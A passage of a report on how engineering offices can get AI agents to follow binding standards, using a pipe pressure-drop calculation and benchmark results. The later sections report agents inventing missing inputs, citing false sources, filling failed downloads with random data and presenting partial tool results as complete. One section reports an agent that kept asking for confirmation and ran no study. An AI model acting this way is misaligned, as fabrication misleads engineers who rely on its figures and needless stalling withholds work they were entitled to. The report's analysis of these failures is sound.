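When the final number is wrong, it helps to know whether the search or the model failed. *IteraSim RAG* (2026), a system that sets up fluid-flow simulations, scores the two separately. One measure checks whether the retrieved text contains the expected settings, before the model writes anything. The other checks whether the simulation finished with every requested setting correct. The published results cover only the retrieval measure, but an office can do the same check by logging the retrieved passages and searching them for "0.15". If the value isn't there, switching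 to a better model won't help. *FAB-Bench* (2026), on semiconductor manufacturing, separates the causes by running several models on one retrieval system and then one model on several retrieval systems.

### A skill

Skills have far more evidence behind them than the other routes, though most of it comes from general agent tests. In the common format, the harness places only each installed skill's name and short description in the model's context. It loads the full instructions only if the model decides from the description that the skill applies. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillBuffBench* that a deployed agent has to pick the right skill from a library of mostly irrelevant ones. They plan to compare a hand-picked skill with a library that the agent must search, but have no results yet.

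The largest gains come from the easier situation, in which a person has already chosen the relevant skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 87 tasks from eight fields with and without such skills, using 18 combinations of model and harness, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with three runs of each task per condition. Skills raised the mean pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points between combinations. On the 14 tasks involving industrial and physical systems, which include power-grid dispatch and control of heating and ventilation, the pass rate rose from 23.9% to 39.6%, so agents with a well-written skill still failed about 60% of the tasks closest to engineering. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), only 79 of the current 87 tasks were in an earlier set of 86, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

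One SkillsBench task resembles having to follow a project standard. It asks which river stations are at risk of flooding, and the US Geological Survey has a standard method for this, based on the Log-Pearson Type III distribution. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the distribution incorrectly, and 1.9% of runs passed. With the skill, which named the method and the function calls it needs, 68.5% passed. Naming the prescribed method evidently helped a great deal, although nearly a third of the runs still failed.

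Li and colleagues conclude that discovering the skill is usually not the bottleneck, but their counts are less reassuring if the standard is mandatory. Agents opened at least one of a task's skills in 46% to 99% of runs, depending on the combination of model and harness, and the average works out at 73%. The harness had a large effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90% of its runs in Google's Gemini CLI and 54% in another harness, OpenHands. In OpenHands, it passed 69% of the runs in which it opened a skill. The reported rates imply that it passed about 34% of the runs in which it didn't, the same as with no skills installed.

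If the skill were a mandatory standard, the agent would do a quarter of the calculations without having seen the rule. But the benchmark's instructions deliberately never mention the skills, and a project has no reason to leave them out. The task can name the skill, or the harness can load it by command.

Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points (4 runs out of 54), so chance could explain some of these cases. But the run records also show plausible causes, such as a skill that led the agent to use a more complex procedure than the task needed, or software it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues suggest that a skill should state its limits and include a simpler fallback. For a mandatory calculation, the standard would have to permit that fallback.

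Gains were also larger with fewer skills and shorter documentation. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, against 10 for tasks with four or more, and tasks with the longest documentation gained almost nothing. Only five tasks had documentation that long, and nobody tested the same skill at different lengths, so these results support limiting a pipe skill to pipes but don't support much beyond that.

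Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported much less favourable results from a second benchmark, *SWE-Skills-Bench*, which tested 98 public skills for software engineering. They used a language model to derive ten tasks from each skill's contents, then ran every task once with the skill and once without it. Repeating this with four combinations of harness and smaller or cheaper models (GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) gave 3,920 pairs. The harness loaded the skill by command, so the agent did not have to find it. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Ninety-two skills had no statistically significant effect, four helped and two did harm. The task descriptions already contained detailed acceptance criteria, which may have left the skills little to add.

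An engineering office can learn more from the failures than from the average. In one task, the agent had to write four files into a folder named `ci/`. The skill contained a template for nearly the same kind of file, but the template's first line named a different folder. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put the files in the right place and passed all 16 checks. With it, the model used a location based on the template and failed 14 of them. The skill lowered the score by at least 50 points in 118 pairs of runs. In 39 of those pairs, output was missing or misplaced only in the run with the skill.

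A company-wide pipe skill with a roughness of 0.045 mm in its worked example could displace a project's value of 0.15 mm in the same way. Han and colleagues therefore advise against templates with fixed paths and values. Li and colleagues, however, found that scripts with ready-made defaults were a feature of the most helpful skills. The two findings are compatible, because a fixed value helps only if it is right for the job. A company-wide skill should tell the agent where the project records its roughness, while a skill written for one project can state the value.

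A skill's effect may not carry over to other software. With Kimi-K2.6 as the model, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness, Codex or Claude Code, and hurt in the other. Many of those effects were small and each task ran only once per condition, so some of these reversals are noise. It still makes sense to test a skill in the harness that will use it.

### A script that encodes the rule

A script can apply the equation instead of the model. In DUCTILE, by Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, the agent interpreted the written procedure and verified company tools did the calculation. For the pipe, a function could accept the length, inside diameter, speed and material, look up the roughness, apply Swamee-Jain and add the margin. It could also reject any material other than steel. An agent that calls this function cannot omit the margin or confuse the two friction factors, but it can still enter the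 outside diameter by mistake, or add the 20% a second time and report 132 kPa.

Agents often write their own code instead of using the script they are given. In SWE-Skills-Bench, one group of tasks was meant to be solved with a particular software library for reading configuration settings. Without the skill, the agent used the library in only 20 of 40 runs. In the rest it wrote its own version, which often passed its own tests but failed the benchmark's. With the skill, it used the library in all 40 runs. A calculation script therefore needs an accompanying instruction that tells the agent to call it. Some skill libraries go further and require the agent to use a tool for every calculation.

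A mistake in the script will probably carry through to the result. Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills, which a fresh agent then used, and pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. One of these skills gave the unit of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script with the corresponding conversion. In both runs that used this skill, the agent accepted the script and its unit without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, according to the benchmark. The maintainers later changed the checker to accept millimetres too, so the correct unit was debatable. The person responsible for the standard should check the script against a hand calculation, and agents should not be able to edit it.

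### When the procedure is binding and when it is advice

The third version of each Buildrix job added the engineer's advice, such as recommended steps, common mistakes and sample code. With the advice, the success rate fell from 79% to 68% and the mean score from 77 to 74. Among 142 matched pairs of runs, the advice improved the score in 40, lowered it in 59 and made no difference in 43. Failures rose from 30 to 45, but a language model that reviewed them attributed four of the extra 15 to faulty tools or configuration.

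When modelling a heat pump, agents given the engineer's workflow followed it step by step in 15 of 18 runs and matched the engineer's own score of 94.4. In eleven runs, at least eight of them without the workflow, agents looked at the model's errors at each outdoor temperature, noticed that the heat pump behaved differently in cold weather, and scored between 99.5 and 100. On another job, choosing a thermal model for a building, the advice steered agents towards heavier statistical testing and more complex models, and the number of successful runs fell from 12 to 6 out of 18.

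Jiang and colleagues treat this as a narrowing of the agents' search, which is fair because the advice was optional. If the heat-pump workflow had been mandatory, the 15 runs that followed it would have been the acceptable ones, and a run that scored 100 by another method would have broken the project's rules. The agent in that run should still report its discovery about cold weather alongside the prescribed result, as a reason to revise the procedure.

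The agents behaved the same way in both readings, so the text has to state whether it is advice or a binding rule. If it is advice, the office should specify the required result and the checks it must pass, and leave the method open. Jiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, which they call preliminary. If it is a binding rule, the text should prescribe the method and forbid substitutes. The office should then test whether agents comply, because an agent can sometimes improve its accuracy score by departing from the rule. If compliance produces poor results, as it might have in the thermal-model job, someone with the authority to change the procedure should correct it.

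### An example entry for the pipe standard

This invented entry could go into a prompt, a skill or a document store, provided that the store returns it in one piece.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Binding. Standard P-12, revision C, clause 4.2. Replaces revision B. |
| Scope | Friction in straight, full steel pipes carrying water, with Re above 5,000. Does not cover plastic pipe, lined pipe, valves or fittings. |
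| Equation | Δp = 1.20 × f × (L / D) × (ρV² / 2), where f = 0.25 / [log₁₀( ε/(3.7D) + 5.74/Re^0.9 )]² and Re = ρVD/μ |
| Symbols | Δp: pressure drop including margin, Pa. f: Darcy friction factor, not Fanning. L: pipe length, m. D: inside diameter, m. V: mean water speed, m/s. ρ: density, kg/m³. μ: viscosity, Pa s. ε: wall roughness, m. Re: Reynolds number, no unit. |
| Source of coefficients | ε = 0.00015 m, from the materials table of P-12, with ageing included. 1.20 is the margin in clause 1.6; apply it once, to the pressure drop and not to the flow. The other constants in f come from Swamee and Jain (1976). |
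| Source of inputs | L and D: approved pipe drawing. V, ρ and μ: design basis. |
| Order of precedence | Adopted code, then design basis, then P-12. If they conflict, use the higher one and report both. If none has a rule, report the gap before using a textbook method. |
| If a value is absent | Do not take it from memory, a handbook or an old calculation. Name the value and the document that should contain it, and leave the result blank until the responsible engineer supplies it. |
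| Check case | L = 100 m, D = 0.150 m, V = 1.5 m/s, ρ = 1000 kg/m³, μ = 0.001 Pa s. Expected: f = 0.0210; 15.8 kPa before the margin; 18.9 kPa after it. |

The check case uses a different pipe from the project's, so a number copied from it will stand out. It includes the friction factor because different mistakes can give the same pressure drop. On this pipe, leaving out the margin gives 15.8 kPa, and so does using the textbook roughness with the margin, but the friction factor is 0.0210 with the first mistake and 0.0176 with the second.

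## Missing inputs: when to ask, assume or stop

The P-12 entry tells the agent to leave the result blank if a value is absent. The agent can only obey if it realizes that a value is absent and works out which one. Handling a missing input therefore takes three steps:

1. Notice that the supplied material does not determine the answer.
2. Identify the value that would determine it.
3. Decide whether to ask for that value, make a declared assumption or stop.

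Stopping means leaving the result blank and noting which input is missing so that someone can deal with it later. An agent that asks also leaves the result blank, but it can do other work while it waits for a reply.

An agent on the pipe project could fail at any of the three. It might use a roughness of 0.045 mm in its script without noticing that nobody supplied one. It might recognize that it can't evaluate the friction formula, but ask for the water temperature when it already has the viscosity. Or it might report that the roughness is missing, then assume a value when it should have asked for one.

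### Noticing a gap and naming it

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a general reasoning test, gives the clearest evidence that these are separate skills. Each problem in its large set of logic, planning and school maths problems is missing one necessary fact. The paper calls a problem underspecified if its target cannot be derived from the known values and the equations that connect them. A sufficient set is a group of unknown values that, once known, would allow the target to be derived, and an efficient question asks for the smallest such set. For the pipe, either the roughness or a measured friction factor would be enough.

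The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparison between tasks is more useful. In one task, a model had to choose the right question from a list. In another, it received a mix of complete and incomplete problems and had to solve each one or answer "not sure".

On maths problems written as equations, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the right clarifying question 97% of the time. When it had to decide whether anything was missing, it scored 22 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed gaps and false alarms. Labelling problems "not sure" at random would have scored 43. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the model's score to 75, so it could spot many of the gaps but rarely did so without them.

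A model that could solve the complete problem didn't always ask the right question either. The same model solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic problems, but picked the right question for only 37% of the incomplete ones. Across models and problems, the rank correlation between solving a problem and naming its missing value was between 0.22 and 0.40, where 1 would mean the two always rise together. In logic and planning, the correlation between detecting a gap and naming it was even lower, at about 0.1. On the planning problems, three of the leading models answered "not sure" less than 5% of the time, although about 42% of the problems were incomplete.

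The jump from 22 to 97 suggests giving the agent a list of every symbol in the prescribed equation. The harness can require a value and a source for each before any calculation starts. An agent that has to fill in a source for ε, the wall roughness, is more likely to notice that it has none.

### Whether reasoning training helps

In general tests published in 2025, reasoning models handled missing information worse than ordinary models, despite working at length before answering. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models' responses were two to four times longer when a question lacked a necessary premise. These models often identified the problem early but didn't commit to that judgement, and kept rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant. Ordinary models gave shorter answers and identified the gap quickly.

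*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models declined fewer of the questions that had no definite answer, and often made up the missing context. Giving one model, s1.1, a larger reasoning budget made it more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. A system prompt describing when not to answer helped both kinds of model.

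The pattern still held in September 2026 for openly available models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested six model families with prompts warning that information might be missing. Even with this warning, the reasoning models were worse at declining than at answering, and the gap was wider than in the non-reasoning versions. They needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify the missing information, and the rest did not improve the decision.

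The researchers also gave a sample of the questions to people and analysed responses from 83 participants. The participants were better than all the reasoning models at recognizing unanswerable questions, and spent about as long on those as on answerable ones. But they were less accurate on maths questions with a missing value than on complete ones, so a human reviewer may also overlook missing data.

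Training can correct much of this. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded four small models for right answers and penalized reasoning that continued after the model had established whether crucial information was missing. Performance on unanswerable questions rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training and test questions came from the same two collections, so the gain might be smaller on engineering work. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that training on questions with missing premises did not harm performance on hard maths problems that had all the necessary information. The share of these problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose slightly, from 86.4% to 86.9% for a Qwen3 model and from 76.7% to 77.8% for a DeepSeek model.

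Reasoning models did comparatively well in two of the engineering tests below, and none of this shows that an office should avoid them. If the harness saves the reasoning, a reviewer can search it for phrases such as "roughness is not given", which may reveal a gap that the agent noticed but never reported.

### What engineering tests found

In *DrafterBench* (Li, Dong and Shao, 2025), the prompt already settles the third step. The 1,920 tasks are built from the drawing revisions that civil engineering firms send to their drafters, such as adding a label inside a marked rectangle. Half of the instructions left out something essential. The agent worked in one turn with nobody to answer questions, so the prompt told it to record the gap with a special tool, skip that item and continue.

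Models often asked the user anyway or inserted a placeholder. The scores, out of 100, are for models from 2024:

| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.5 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.0 | 60.4 |

Qwen2.5-72B scored highest on complete instructions and second lowest on incomplete ones. These drops in score understate the problem, because a response earned 30 points if its code could run. When an instruction covered several objects, a model could also earn marks on the fully specified ones without recording that information was missing for the others.

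Asking for the missing input would have been sensible in a chat, but in an unattended job it leaves the work unfinished. A placeholder is worse because it may end up on the drawing. The prompts repeated the rule, but the models ignored it in a significant share of the subtasks.

The one reasoning model, o1, recorded missing values well, but Li and colleagues found that it also recorded some vague values as missing. In *DrafterBench*, the agent should choose a sensible value when an instruction is vague, such as a drafter's request to move a table "a little". The score for o1 fell from 89.8 on precise instructions to 74.0 on vague ones. The prompt for text revisions may partly excuse o1's mislabelling, because it includes an instruction not to assume necessary information that the command describes vaguely, which seems to conflict with the marking.

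In a newer test, models were much more likely to proceed when they shouldn't than to hold back unnecessarily. *VEHBench* (Su, Luo and Hu, 2026) tested 12 models on designing vibration energy harvesters, small devices that power sensors from the shaking of a machine or structure. In the first stage, the model receives a design brief that may be complete, incomplete or physically infeasible, and it must propose a design, request information or decline. A program marks the choice, so the result doesn't depend on grading by another language model.

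The average rate of over-action (starting a design from an incomplete or infeasible brief) was 0.683. The average rate of failing to catch missing information was 0.635, and the rate of unnecessary refusal was only 0.085. On the combined measure for this stage, Qwen3-Max scored highest with 0.574, GPT-5.4 scored 0.428, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last with 0.207. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came third and fourth, and R1 did better than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, contrary to the pattern in the general tests.

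Success at this stage was also a poor predictor of success at the later ones. GPT-5.4 came fifth at judging briefs but first at ranking finished designs by a stated policy. An office that chose its agent for the quality of its designs could easily get one that starts work on a brief with missing information.

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses whether a new power plant or large electricity user can connect to the grid. Each assessment needs a connection point, a capacity in megawatts and a type, such as solar or load. Ordinary code checks the request before the language model sees it, and returns a fixed question if a required field is empty.

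An earlier version sometimes filled the gap with a default and ran the study. With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, it correctly handled none of the five requests that lacked a connection point and two of the five that lacked a capacity. After Shamseldein tightened the check in February 2026, the agent correctly handled all 15 incomplete requests, including five that lacked the type. The developer wrote and ran this small test, and the perfect score mostly reflects code that looks for three known fields. Such a check is still a good design for any calculation with a fixed list of inputs. The pipe script could stop when the roughness is missing, though a check for an empty field wouldn't catch a value the agent had invented.

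### When the missing item is a rule

An agent can notice a missing roughness because it leaves a variable in an equation without a value. It may not notice a missing margin, because the Darcy-Weisbach equation can still be solved without the 20% clause.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest general agent test of this difference. It adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and compiling reports. Each task has a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context (the inputs and sources an agent needs) or the constraints (what it may do or access) are ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

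Huang and colleagues scored completion and compliance separately, and required both for success. An agent completed the task if it produced the required output by the required steps. It complied if it broke none of the constraints in the complete version, including any that the agent's own version left out.

Nobody replied when an agent asked a question. To estimate what a reply would have been worth, the researchers replaced the outcome of each run that contained a question:

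J′ = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, C is 1 if the agent asked for information, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The average of J′ is the estimated success rate. This estimate is biased upward because it assumes that the reply restores everything that was missing.

| Information supplied | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success with replies |
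|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Missing context usually prevented the agents from finishing. They also used about 55% more tokens than on tasks with full context, probably because they were searching for what was missing. In some of the unfinished runs the agent behaved well, since a run counts as incomplete even when the agent correctly asks for the information and waits.

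The completion rate was unchanged when constraints were missing, but none of these runs succeeded. A finished task is therefore no evidence that the agent had all the rules. The zero success rate doesn't show that agents disobey rules, because they had no way of knowing the missing ones. The estimated gains also imply that agents asked a question in only about 5% of these runs, so replies would have changed little. On the pipe project, the equivalent is an agent that never receives P-12 and reports 74.7 kPa without asking a question.

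Agents asked for clarification much more often in one harness, NullClaw, than in the other three (26.6% of runs against 8.5% to 10.7%, averaged over the six incomplete versions). Success on complete tasks was a poor predictor of success on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two best models with full information, but ranked fourth and fifth out of five when something was unclear or missing.

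These are office and command-line tasks with a five-minute time limit, so the percentages won't carry over to engineering, but the difference between the two kinds of gap probably will. An agent can be made to check for missing values, but a person has to make sure it has the governing standard.

### A decision rule for the pipe

*QuestBench* treats all missing necessary values alike. Under its definition, a pipe calculation is equally incomplete whether it lacks the water temperature or the pipe roughness, because either gap prevents an exact answer. An engineer would treat the two gaps differently, because the temperature hardly affects the result but the roughness could change which pump to buy.

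The agent can find out which kind of gap it has by running the calculation at both ends of a plausible range. Suppose the design basis gives the density as 1000 kg/m³ but omits the temperature, and with it the viscosity. The water could be anywhere from 10 to 30 °C. With the project's roughness of 0.15 mm and its 20% margin, the results are:

- At 10 °C the viscosity is 0.00131 Pa s, the Reynolds number 153,000 and the friction factor 0.0233, which gives 111.8 kPa.
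- At 30 °C the viscosity is 0.00080 Pa s, the Reynolds number 250,000 and the friction factor 0.0228, which gives 109.2 kPa.

The two results differ by only 2%. Temperature has little effect because the roughness term in the friction formula is several times larger than the Reynolds-number term. Allowing for the slightly lower density of warm water would reduce the second figure to 108.8 kPa.

Now suppose the temperature is known, so the viscosity is 0.001 Pa s as before, but the roughness is missing. It could be as low as 0.045 mm, the textbook value for new steel, or as high as 0.26 mm, a common handbook value for cast iron and a reasonable stand-in for badly corroded steel.

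| Missing input | Range tried | Pressure drop with margin | Highest exceeds lowest by | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water temperature | 10 to 30 °C | 109.2 to 111.8 kPa | 2% | Declare an assumption |
| Wall roughness | 0.045 to 0.26 mm | 89.6 to 125.1 kPa | 40% | Ask |

The general rule has four steps:

1. If the project reserves the input for a person, ask. If nobody can answer, stop.
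2. Otherwise, calculate the result at the lowest and highest plausible values of the input.
3. If the results differ by less than a limit that the project has set, and every value in the range leads to the same decision, declare an assumption and report the range.
4. If not, ask. If nobody can answer, stop and report both results.

The third step needs both conditions because a small difference can matter near a threshold. If 115 kPa is available for friction, the temperature doesn't affect the decision. If only 111 kPa is available, the pump is adequate at 30 °C but not at 10 °C, so the agent should ask even though the difference is only 2%.

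A useful declared assumption might read: "Water temperature taken as 10 °C because the design basis gives none. Over 10 to 30 °C the result is 109.2 to 111.8 kPa." The agent chose 10 °C because it is the cautious end of the range for sizing a pump.

The P-12 entry as written forbids even this assumption. An office that wants to allow it should add the exception and its permitted range to the entry. Otherwise, the agent has to choose between a written rule and its own view of what is reasonable.

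### What the rule cannot settle

Choosing the range also takes judgement, and a bad range gives false reassurance. Suppose the agent assumes that the pipe is new and sets its roughness range at 0.04 to 0.05 mm. The result then varies by only 3%, from 88.3 to 90.9 kPa, so under the rule the agent goes ahead. The project's answer is 110.3 kPa, far above both values. The model would have drawn both the assumption and the evidence that it was harmless from its memory of textbook values. Ranges should therefore come from the office's own table or from the responsible engineer.

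The test also has to cover the whole calculation. With a roughness of 0.045 mm instead of 0.15 mm, the same temperature range would change the result by about 5%, so a range that is harmless for one pipe may not be for another. If roughness and temperature are both missing, the agent should vary them together, which widens the result to between 87.8 and 126.3 kPa. Checking only the extremes works here because the pressure drop rises steadily with roughness and viscosity. If a quantity can peak between the extremes, as the vibration of a structure can near its natural frequency, the agent also has to try intermediate values.

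An agent should never assume certain inputs, however little they change the result. P-12 prescribes the roughness, for example, so an agent without that value lacks part of the standard and may lack other parts too. It should not pick a roughness even if the pump had 130 kPa to spare and every value in the range would pass. Nor should it assume the edition of a design code, a safety margin, the strength of the soil at a site, or the load that a client has agreed to, because either somebody is accountable for the value or only a measurement can supply it.

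The *DrafterBench* prompt for adding text to a drawing lists four inputs that the agent must never assume: the file, the page, the rectangle and the text itself. The agent may choose sensible values for anything else, such as the font. A project could similarly divide the inputs of each standard calculation into two lists, one of inputs the agent must never assume and one of inputs it may. The agent should not assume any input that is on neither list, because the person who wrote the lists may not have thought of it.

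### The cost of asking

An agent that asks too many questions is also unsafe, because people stop reading them carefully. Shamseldein also ran GPT-4o in *Grid-Mind* on eight requests that already contained everything it needed. It kept asking for further confirmation and didn't run a single study. DeepSeek-V3 ran the right study for five of the eight, and Shamseldein attributes most of the agent's failures on complete and unusual requests to its strict clarification policy. Eight requests are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a measure that helps an agent handle incomplete requests can make it fail on complete ones. A test of an agent's questions should include both complete and incomplete requests.

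In principle, a question is worth asking when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the assumption leads to a wrong decision, L is the cost of that decision, and c is the cost of asking. If an answer takes an hour of delay worth £100 and replacing a wrong pump costs £5,000, asking pays off once the chance exceeds 2%. Nobody can estimate p that precisely, least of all the agent that wants to make the assumption. The inequality is still useful for setting a policy, because it shows why an office should tolerate more questions about pumps than about fonts. It also does not apply to reserved inputs, where the agent has no authority to make the trade.

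The engineering evidence suggests that most agents should be encouraged to ask more often. In *VEHBench*, agents wrongly went ahead far more often than they wrongly refused. An unnecessary question about the pipe also does much less harm than an undersized pump.

The time an engineer spends on an agent's questions depends largely on how the agent asks them. The agent should check all the inputs before it starts and send one list of questions instead of interrupting the engineer six times. P-12 already calls for each question to include the value and its source document, and the agent should also state the effect on the result. For the pipe, it could ask a question that an engineer can answer in a minute: "The materials table of P-12 has no roughness for this pipe. Values from 0.045 to 0.26 mm give 89.6 to 125.1 kPa. Which value applies?"

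While it waits, the agent can do anything that doesn't depend on the answer, such as calculating the Reynolds number or checking the pipe length against the drawing, but it should not size the pump. The harness also has to specify who receives the questions and how long the agent should wait. In an overnight job with nobody on duty, the agent should record the question, leave the pressure drop blank and move on to the next pipe.

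## Invented values and calculations wrongly reported as solved

If an agent invents a missing input and reports a pressure drop, an engineer can't tell from the number that anything was missing, as they could if the result had been left blank. An agent can also describe a problem honestly in its text but still mark the calculation as solved. Software that reads only the mark will then miss the problem.

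### Four kinds of unsupported value

Suppose P-12's materials table gives no roughness for the pipe, but the agent reports a pressure drop anyway. The roughness it used could be any of four kinds of value.

It could be a declared assumption, which a reviewer can accept or change.

An invented value could be an undeclared default, an ordinary value that the agent or its software supplies without reporting it. Defaults often enter through code. For example, the agent writes a function in which roughness defaults to 0.045 mm, calls it without specifying a roughness, and reports the pressure drop without mentioning roughness.

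The value could be a placeholder, entered only because a required field can't be empty. Zero is a common choice. In the friction formula, a roughness of zero describes a perfectly smooth pipe, so the calculation runs normally and gives 74.6 kPa with the 20% margin. By coincidence, the textbook answer without the margin is almost the same, 74.7 kPa, so a reviewer could easily think the mistake was leaving out the margin.

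An invented value may also come with a false source, such as "0.045 mm (P-12, materials table)" when the table contains no such figure. This is the most dangerous kind because careful reviewers look for a citation, and many will stop checking once they see one.

| Kind of value | What the output shows for roughness | Pressure drop with margin | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared assumption | 0.045 mm, assumed, new commercial steel | 89.6 kPa | The label |
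| Undeclared default | Nothing | 89.6 kPa | Reading the script |
| Placeholder | 0 mm | 74.6 kPa | A range check that excludes zero |
| False source | 0.045 mm, from P-12 | 89.6 kPa | Opening P-12 |

All four pass a format check. The check tests whether the required fields are present and hold the right type of data, so it can confirm that the roughness is a number but not that anybody supplied it. *System 1 agents* (2026), a general test of tool calls, shows that such a check can miss nearly all invented values. It estimates that a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, invented a value in 5.5% to 5.7% of its 1,266 calls, or about 70. Only one call broke the format rules.

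The format of the reply can itself cause a model to invent an answer. *PhantomFill* (2026) gave models questions that the supplied material could not answer and changed only the form of the reply. In one case, a required field for sentiment had no option for "no evidence", and the model filled it with an invented answer in all 40 trials. When the field was required, an instruction in the prompt had no effect on four of the six models. The riskiest design was a fixed list of answers that did not let the model decline to answer. A form that offers only "new", "aged" and "corroded" for a pipe's condition has this fault, because an agent that doesn't know the condition still has to pick one.

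*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports several of these problems in agents developed for the earth sciences. After a download failed, one agent filled variables with random numbers and named them as if they were the output of a scientific model. Another answer put an inland city about 392 km from the coast. The figure was roughly right, but it came from the language model's memory and looked the same as figures taken from data. Agents also produced lookup tables that cited real datasets but weren't derived from them. The developers now ban synthetic substitutes and require a tool that can't reach its source to return an explicit failure that states what is missing.

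*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that carry out research, gave models an entirely empty dataset. Every model generated synthetic data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, and the models differed only in whether they disclosed this. Disclosure lets a reviewer discard the data, but an engineering agent given an empty materials table should stop instead of inventing values.

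### Guesses that turn out to be right

A default is hardest to notice when it happens to be correct. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) found many such cases in a general test of models from 2024. The test included 599 requests with necessary details removed. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" Each model had to state whether it had enough information, and GPT-4o then judged whether the final answer satisfied the request.

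Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected that information was missing in 42% of the requests, GPT-4o in 18% and the smallest Llama model in 2%. GPT-4o passed 36% of the tasks and Claude 31%. In 33% of the requests, GPT-4o wrongly reported that it had enough information but still gave an answer that passed. For example, a model might treat "the stock" in a question about performance as the S&P 500 index. When a person was available to answer questions, GPT-4o and Claude each passed 61% of the tasks.

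These models are long out of date, but the scoring problem remains. An agent that always uses 0.045 mm will look reliable on a project whose standard happens to prescribe that value. It will then give the wrong answer on the P-12 project, and people will be less likely to check it because of its earlier record.

### When a tool returns only part of the data

The most detailed evidence on why agents invent answers comes from a general test of agents. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the agents' tools. Their 30 tasks each needed two to seven tool calls, such as reading a file, querying a database and adding up the results. Every task had a known answer and a second way to reach it.

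In each faulted run, one of nine faults affected the first call to a chosen tool. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases had a 50% chance of clearing on a retry; the other six persisted. Four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) attempted every suitable combination of task and fault three times, for 2,100 runs in total.

Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known one and put it in one of three classes:

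- correct, including answers reached by a valid workaround;
- fabricated, meaning that the answer asserted wrong or unsupported values;
- honest failure, meaning that the agent reported the data as unavailable or gave no result.

Sorting the runs by outcome was much more consistent than sorting them by type of behaviour. On a sample of 216 runs, two other models agreed on the outcome in 94% of cases and on the behaviour in 67%.

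| Fault | What the agent received | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | A shortened or altered result that looked normal | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Corrupted data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | A refusal from the operating system | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | No reply in time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | A message that the service was unavailable | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
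| Login required | A refusal for lack of credentials | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script error | A script that stopped with an error code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | A message that the item did not exist | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | A message that the database was in use | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents fabricated by far the most when they received partial results. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, with no error message, and reported total revenue of 32,000, but the full table added up to 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", where the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and bases its answer on it.

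"Fabricated" covers more than invented values here. The agent with half a sales table correctly added real, sourced numbers, but presented the sum as the total for the whole table. The same mistake could happen on the pipe project if a drawing schedule listed the 200 m of pipe in several lengths and the tool returned rows covering only 120 m. The agent would then report 66.2 kPa instead of 110.3 kPa, and a search for unsourced values would not find the error.

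Kaynar and colleagues report two fabrication rates that are easy to misread. The first is 27.8% on partial and malformed data. Such faults occurred in 609 runs, but the rate covers only the 554 in which the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues treat these agents as having accepted the data, but an agent could doubt a result without requesting it again. Some also had nothing to doubt, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs with a partial-success fault. The second rate is 11% to 15% after outright refusals (permission denied or login required), whatever the number of retries.

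Both figures are correct, but nearly all the difference between degraded data and refusals comes from partial results. Malformed data on its own led to fabrication in 16.4% of runs, about the same as a denied permission, so the comparison does not show that degraded data in general is worse than refusals.

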